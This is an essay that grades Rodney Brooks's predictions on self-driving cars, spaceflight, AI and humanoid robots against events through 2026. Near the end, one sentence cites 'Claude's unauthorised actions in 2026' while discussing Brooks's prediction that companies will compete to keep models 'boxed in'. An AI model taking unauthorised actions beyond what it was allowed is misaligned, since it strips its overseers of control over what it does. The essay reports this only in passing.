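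### How much do people help Waymo's cars?

Brooks has long complained that self-driving car companies hide the people who assist their cars remotely. Waymo's remote workers became much more visible in February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about such workers. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo maintains that these agents advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive" them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based response team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

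Waymo's *Advice, Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each week, the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

These figures cast doubt on the reports Brooks cited in January 2025 of one human intervention every one to two miles. At that rate, with the cars driving four million miles a week, each agent would have to handle a new request every 11 to 21 seconds, day and night. That is barely possible even if most requests need only a click, though the cars may have needed more help in 2024. His January 2026 figure, "every few miles", is easier to believe. The figures also weaken his argument that paying remote staff eats into the savings from having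 no driver. One agent for every 43 cars costs far less than one driver per car, even after adding the gig workers Waymo pays around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks has a stronger argument about reliability. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Although the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. Waymo paused the service and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A human taxi driver would not have needed to check with anyone, and an earthquake could cut the cars' connection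 to staff as well as power to the traffic lights.

Remote advice may also be dangerous. The companies all told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice, but Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 areas of the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Fortune* reported that month that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. At that rate it gives as many rides every eight weeks as it gave in all of 2024. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that large-scale use of remotely assisted cars would be dead for a decade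 or two unless Waymo could expand fast enough within two years and come within sight of a profit. Waymo has clearly met the condition on expansion.

Brooks had also written that the promise of safer cars was "not holding up with real data", and that the industry's 70 million miles were too few to support broad conclusions. Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Fortune* reported that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

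Waymo's cars have had trouble on freeways. On 5 November three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, while continuing rides on city streets. It had already pulled back from freeways in May.

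Waymo's growth makes Brooks's early verdict on 50 cities less certain than it looked in July. He expected ten cities by the end of 2026, and Waymo has passed that. If it has 15 and triples again in 2027, as it roughly did in 2026, it will have 45. A count by city could well be higher than 15, because the original prediction was about 50 of the 100 biggest cities, and one metropolitan area can contain several of them. Chandler, for example, was the 84th largest by Brooks's own account. The prediction will probably still come true, since tripling gets harder as a company grows, but Brooks could have waited until January 2028 to judge it.

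None of Waymo's American rivals is close to matching it. Cruise suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. A human-driven car had thrown the pedestrian into its path. General Motors closed Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending nearly a decade and $10 billion on it. Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In July 2026 Brooks said that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver on board or following in another car.

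### Executives and electric cars

Brooks made his predictions partly in response to the car industry's own. In March 2017 he recorded a list of forecasts by executives, and he has tracked them ever since. His count of the list has varied between 20 and 23. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 had passed their dates, and he judged that none had come true, even late. Audi had promised full autonomy by 2017, and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one of them, but Tesla had none on the road that year.

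Brooks was much closer than the executives about fully driverless cars, but not about remotely assisted ones. Someone who expected a Waymo-style taxi in 2021, the year Ford hoped to bring its own technology to market, would have been about three years too early, while Brooks was eight years too late.

Brooks also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. By January 2023 he wondered whether he had been too pessimistic, but their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so in July 2026 he marked the prediction accurate and said the date was probably "wildly optimistic".

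### How hard was the test?

Of the 18 predictions about cars, 17 have only a NET date or NIML. Such a prediction fails if the event comes early and succeeds otherwise, even if the event comes decades late or never. Someone who believed that no new form of transport would ever work could have made the same 17 predictions and earned the same grades. The exception is the prediction that a city will ban human drivers BY 2031. Brooks says no city has given this any thought, "except perhaps Singapore".

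In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) himself questioned whether he deserved credit for predicting that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves would not happen for a while. Neither had happened, because nobody was working on them. He changed the verdict on the lanes to too optimistic. But a year later he marked the garage prediction as correct, while noting that still nobody seemed to be trying.

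The spaceflight table is a better test, because it has four BY dates. Two came true. Virgin Galactic flew people to the edge of space in December 2018, just before the 2018 deadline ended, and SpaceX launched people into orbit from the United States in 2020, ahead of the 2021 deadline. Brooks also expected a second American company to launch people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing took until June 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, which can no longer happen, since Virgin Galactic is building new vehicles and Blue Origin has paused its flights for two years. All six NET dates he has graded, which predicted only that something would not happen before a given year, were right. Four BY dates are very few, but both misses were too optimistic, which fits his view that technology takes longer than even cautious people expect.

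The scorecard covers only what Brooks thought to predict. The largest surprise he admits to is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote the tables and 582 times by January 2026. The total grew by about 38% a year for eight years, which he says he certainly did not foresee. This is a serious omission for someone whose main claim is that deployment is slow, but it doesn't count against him on the scorecard because he had made no prediction about it. He has become more pessimistic about Mars. He originally predicted a permanent colony no earlier than 2036, and now expects no settlement before 2050.

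Brooks also gives no probabilities. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose he had given a 5% chance that a taxi like Waymo's would arrive before 2032. If Waymo's service counts, he would score 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. With a 40% chance, he would score 0.36. "NET 2032" could mean either probability, so readers can't tell how large his error would be.

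Finally, Brooks grades his own predictions. He is willing to mark himself down, and he refused to let anyone, including himself, blame missed dates on Covid, because his predictions are about how much unexpected events delay things. By January 2023 he had marked 14 dates accurate and one, about AI, too pessimistic. But in his July 2026 post he presents both of its early spaceflight verdicts as proof that he was correct, then concedes a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about the weekly tourist flights.

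Readers have raised the same concerns. In an online discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one anonymous commenter suggested moving the predictions to a third-party platform such as Metaculus. Another complained that the bar for self-driving was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could clear it. That overstates the problem, because a Waymo that never needed remote help would clear it, but an outside grader would have had to settle the definition before seeing the result. Nobody appears to have published a full independent grading, and press coverage is no substitute for one. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), in the Los Angeles Times, welcomed the scorecard and said that sceptics had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. Less than three years after that order, Waymo reached half a million rides a week.

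## How have the predictions on robots and AI done?

Brooks's robotics and AI table has 14 predictions. Three concern doubts about deep learning among academics, the technical press and investors. He dated the academics' doubts BY 2017, although he published the table on 1 January 2018 and noted that they had already begun. The other 11 are more informative:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's view by July 2026 |
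|---|---|---|
| Popular press starts running stories that the deep-learning era is over | BY 2020 | Happened |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Happened in 2023, with LLMs |
| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to measure progress | NET 2022 | Happened |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
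| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demonstration; 2028 graded early as accurate |
| Robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Accurate, graded early |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable NET 2035 | No demonstration; products open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
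| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands humans as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

### Did anything replace deep learning?

Brooks predicted that the press would start saying the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he counted this as fulfilled because outlets such as *The Economist* had begun to report that deep learning had been oversold, which is a weaker claim. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only months earlier.

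He counts LLMs as the next big thing. In 2018 he had added that researchers would already be working on it and have published papers about it. "Attention Is All You Need", a Google paper from June 2017, had introduced the network design behind LLMs. Brooks admits he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date. In January 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

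However, LLMs are deep learning, as Brooks's own writing makes clear. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he notes that the promises made about both technologies rely on deep learning. He also describes LLMs as the same kind of network as before with many more layers. In his defence, people in 2018 mostly associated deep learning with labelling images and recognising speech, and LLMs were a large enough change to count as something new. But he predicted something "beyond deep learning", and a new use for deep learning does not meet that description.

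If LLMs don't count, the prediction is undecided, because its BY 2027 deadline has another year to run. Either way, Brooks had assumed that deep learning would reach its limits and something else would take over. Companies instead built much larger deep-learning systems, which worked better than almost anyone had expected. He has credited himself with both predictions even though the assumption behind them was wrong.

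### Agents that remember

In January 2024 Brooks said that ChatGPT had met half of his requirements for a conversational agent. It could hold a spoken conversation without falling into recognisable patterns, but its only memory was its token buffer, the limited stretch of text the model can process at once. Two years later he judged that his prediction had been too optimistic. He wrote that an LLM would need some form of episodic memory outside the buffer, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

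A simple version of that outside memory already existed. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to past conversations in April 2025. Features like this store notes or old conversations and copy the relevant parts into the buffer when the user returns. Coding agents also keep notes in files to help with projects that last for days. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

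Companies do not yet continuously update the models themselves in this way, but the 2018 prediction required only long-term context, which ordinary users now have, if imperfectly. Brooks now wants an agent that talks as if it understands human emotions and expectations, which is a much higher standard. He loses a point on the scorecard by being this strict, but the strictness also helps his general argument that AI takes longer than people expect.

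### Scientists and programmers

In January 2025, Brooks denied that AI was about to replace scientists or programmers. He accepted that people's tasks might shift but insisted that "the jobs are not going away" (quoted by Wladawsky-Berger).

Mathematics is the hardest test of his claim about scientists. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, by constructing a counterexample.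 Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

Brooks's statement is literally true because mathematicians still have jobs, but some now describe a very different job. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. AI had generated all the main ideas, they wrote, though this had seemed the part of research safest from automation. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas.

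These results also count against Brooks's view of LLMs. In May 2025 he wrote that they cannot reason or tell truth from falsehood and can only predict likely next words, and he compared their fluency to a con artist's. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones, however fluent it sounds. Brooks could reply that a checker is exactly the kind of outside control he says LLMs need, but it can only reject bad arguments, so the model still has to find a good one.

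Brooks has been sceptical about AI that writes programs for much longer. In 1988 he listed forecasts that had aged badly, including a 1962 prediction by the Stanford professor Bernard Widrow that people would talk to neural networks and the networks would write programs. Rereading the list in 2025, Brooks conceded that Widrow had been right about the direction. He still thought the forecast was unjustified when Widrow made it, because Widrow planned a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights and LLMs need more than a billion times as many. He also admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's claim.

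When Brooks first tried programming with ChatGPT, while adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions for using library calls that did not exist. By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called coding a narrow field and credited controls around the models more than further training.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. But writing code is only part of producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026).

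The employment figures are less favorable to Brooks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in fields affected by AI. In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and that AI was only a possible cause. So even if Brooks is right about today's programmers, he may be wrong about the students who hoped to join them.

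The Ledger also lists evidence that supports Brooks. It includes reports that Meta abandoned a plan to replace 60% of some teams with AI agents, and that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

Brooks meant his predictions to temper inflated expectations, but most expectations for AI software were too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did worst, and AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. By contrast, the car executives on Brooks's list were wrong by years.

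### Homes, deliveries and care

Brooks has done much better on robots. In July 2026 he said that nobody had plausibly demonstrated a robot delivering a package from the street into a house. A car manufacturer and a humanoid company made a film showing this in 2019, with a wide pavement and only three steps, and he thinks the field has barely got closer to doing even that in reality. The small robots that deliver food need at least three people: one to load the food, one to take it out, and a remote operator in case of problems.

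His prediction about elderly care covers tasks such as getting someone out of bed, washing them and helping them use the toilet. A few laboratories have shown robots doing one such task, but Brooks considers none of them reliable. Today's robots cannot sense and control force well enough to support a frail person safely. He regrets being right, because many people now aged 40 to 65 may have nobody to look after them. He blames governments and other funders for not paying for the basic research.

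His verdict on homes is more questionable. He says no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can handle a real home's clutter and steps, and that the "homes" in company videos are film sets. But four-legged robots have climbed stairs for years. Brooks excludes small ones because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful once they arrive. Neither condition appears in the 2018 prediction, which was only about whether a robot could get around the house. If four-legged robots counted, one could argue that the demonstration came before 2026 and that he was too pessimistic. His better objection is that four-legged robots are wider than people, slip, and cannot open unfamiliar doors as a child can.

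Among robot hands, Brooks sees progress only in suction grippers, which have become good at picking packages out of jumbled piles. Hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly, and factories still mostly use grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

### Are humanoids learning from the wrong data?

The case for humanoids is that one machine could do any manual job without changes to the workplace. To do that, it would need hands about as good as a person's. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will manage this within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the phrase in *Fortune* as a criticism of Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's vision of the future. Some investors share that vision and have asked Brooks why he builds wheeled warehouse robots when humanoids will do most human jobs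 in two years.

Figure and Tesla train their humanoid robots on video. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and a neural network learns to copy them. The companies are betting that robots can learn from enough data, without hand-written rules, as systems for speech, images and language did.

Brooks argues that engineers did more of the work in those three cases than this account suggests:

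- Speech systems do not usually learn from a raw microphone signal. Engineers first cut it into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split those into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of the telephone network.
- Image systems look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima based this design on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.
- LLMs learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time, after software has divided it into tokens (words and parts of words).

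In each case people already knew how to record the important information and play it back to someone else, which nobody can do for touch.

Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show why touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she drops matches, fumbles, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

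He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. They learn a policy, a rule that determines the robot's next action from what its sensors detect at that moment. People seem instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Brooks is confident that both criticisms will hold for at least ten years. He also suggests, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

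The match experiment is weaker evidence than Brooks suggests. The woman lit the match, although she had presumably never practised without feeling in her fingertips. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, but a robot that took 28 seconds to light a match and worked all night might be worth buying. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed. Yet he had told another reader, who mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch, that humanoid makers are betting on human dexterity "at the same speed as humans".

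A third reader compared robots with LLMs. Sceptics used to argue that a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. LLMs mastered it anyway, so perhaps robots could learn dexterity from enough video. The same reader also raised a good objection, which is that LLMs learned from the internet and no comparable data exists for hand movements.

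Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has produced more direct evidence against Brooks. His essay cites a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as an Olympics for humanoids. In December 2025 the company reported that its robots had done several of these tasks, including washing a greasy pan and using a key. The robots learned each task from demonstrations and had cameras and two-fingered grippers, but no sense of touch. They were not humanoids, which fits Brooks's view that useful robots will mostly have other kinds of hands and bodies.

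He also wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers. Huang said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few years away". Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved plastic containers in a Georgia warehouse for a paying customer since 2024. A paying customer does not prove that the work is profitable, but the job takes very little dexterity, and ten more years looks too long for something this simple.

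*Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Google is putting its Gemini models inside humanoids and wants one AI system that can move between robot bodies. If this works, what one robot learns could help others, which would ease the shortage of training data. But even humanoid makers have tried to lower expectations. Brooks quotes Agility's chief technology officer, who said in December 2025 that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

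### Why stand three metres away?

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. People walk on springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Most humanoid robots have stiff legs, and when they start to lose their balance, powerful motors add energy to correct it. If the robot falls anyway, that energy can swing a metal leg into someone nearby.

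The danger from humanoid robots grows quickly with size, though small ones seem safe. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, so Brooks reckons that it needs at least eight times as much energy to balance. If it topples over, it releases 16 times as much energy, because it weighs eight times as much and its centre of mass falls twice as far.

An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall. Companies can build lighter robots, but those are too weak to hold up an elderly person, one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do. This is Brooks's most persuasive argument about humanoids because it doesn't depend on how well AI learns.

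A commenter who appears to work for Agility replied that a factory can keep humanoids in an area away from people, as it does with other industrial robots. He also expected that within 24 months, or by about September 2027, a humanoid would be able to leave that area safely. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. Keeping robots away from people is reasonable in a factory but would not work in a home.

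### What is still open?

Three of the open predictions compare machines with animals or children, and they will be hard to grade. The mouse prediction requires an AI system for which no day repeats another, and Brooks said in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it. An agent that starts each morning with notes from the day before arguably meets that description already, unless Brooks also requires the model itself to change. The robot dog only has to "seem" intelligent, attentive and faithful, so an owner could judge it. But the third machine must have a "real idea" of its own existence or understand humans as a six-year-old does. Even if a chatbot in a robot body talked fluently about what people want and believe, Brooks and his critics could disagree about whether it understood any of it.

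*Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025) contains Brooks's five newer predictions. One is about self-driving cars. In another, he expects successful quantum computers to simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs. The other three continue his arguments about AI and robots.

Brooks predicts that useful LLMs will be able to explain which data led to their answers, and that companies will compete over ways to keep them "boxed in". He gives Gemini's links to sources as an early example of such explanations. A link lets a user check an answer but doesn't show which training data produced it, so the first prediction is further from coming true than he implies. The second already looks right, since Claude's unauthorised actions in 2026 showed how important the limits around a model are.

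Today's neural networks still use a model of the neuron from 1960, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results with a threshold, and squeezes the total into a fixed range. Brooks expects several promising alternatives by 2036 but no clear winner. Companies have good reason to look for an alternative, because training is expensive and the largest models' weights fill more than a terabyte, far too much for a phone. Brooks assumes research will continue at its old pace, which is less certain now that AI does some of it.

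**Humanoids.** Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. That makes the dexterity prediction harder to test than the one about safety, since regulators will have to decide whether walking robots may work beside people.

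Brooks also expects the word "humanoid" to change meaning. He says that within about fifteen years, successful humanoids will have wheels, and some will have one or three arms.

In November 2026 Brooks returned to the limits of deep learning in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, which compares today's machine learning with steam power. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines in 1712, and more than fifty years later a better design let them power factories. By about 1838 they could carry cargo profitably across an ocean, and in 1884 the steam turbine made large-scale electricity generation possible. But steam lost out to other ways of powering cars, and it was never suitable for aeroplanes. Power stations still use it, though by Brooks's account it stopped leading to new inventions around 1900.

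Brooks accepts that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success", but says they too may stop producing advances. Since a replacement would take decades to develop, he wants researchers to work on one now. This is sensible advice, and much more cautious than his 2018 table, in which he predicted stories about the end of deep learning within three years. He now says nobody knows when the current methods will stop working. The comparison with steam does not suggest that it will be soon, because the turbine arrived 172 years after the first mine pumps, and neural networks are only about 80 years old.
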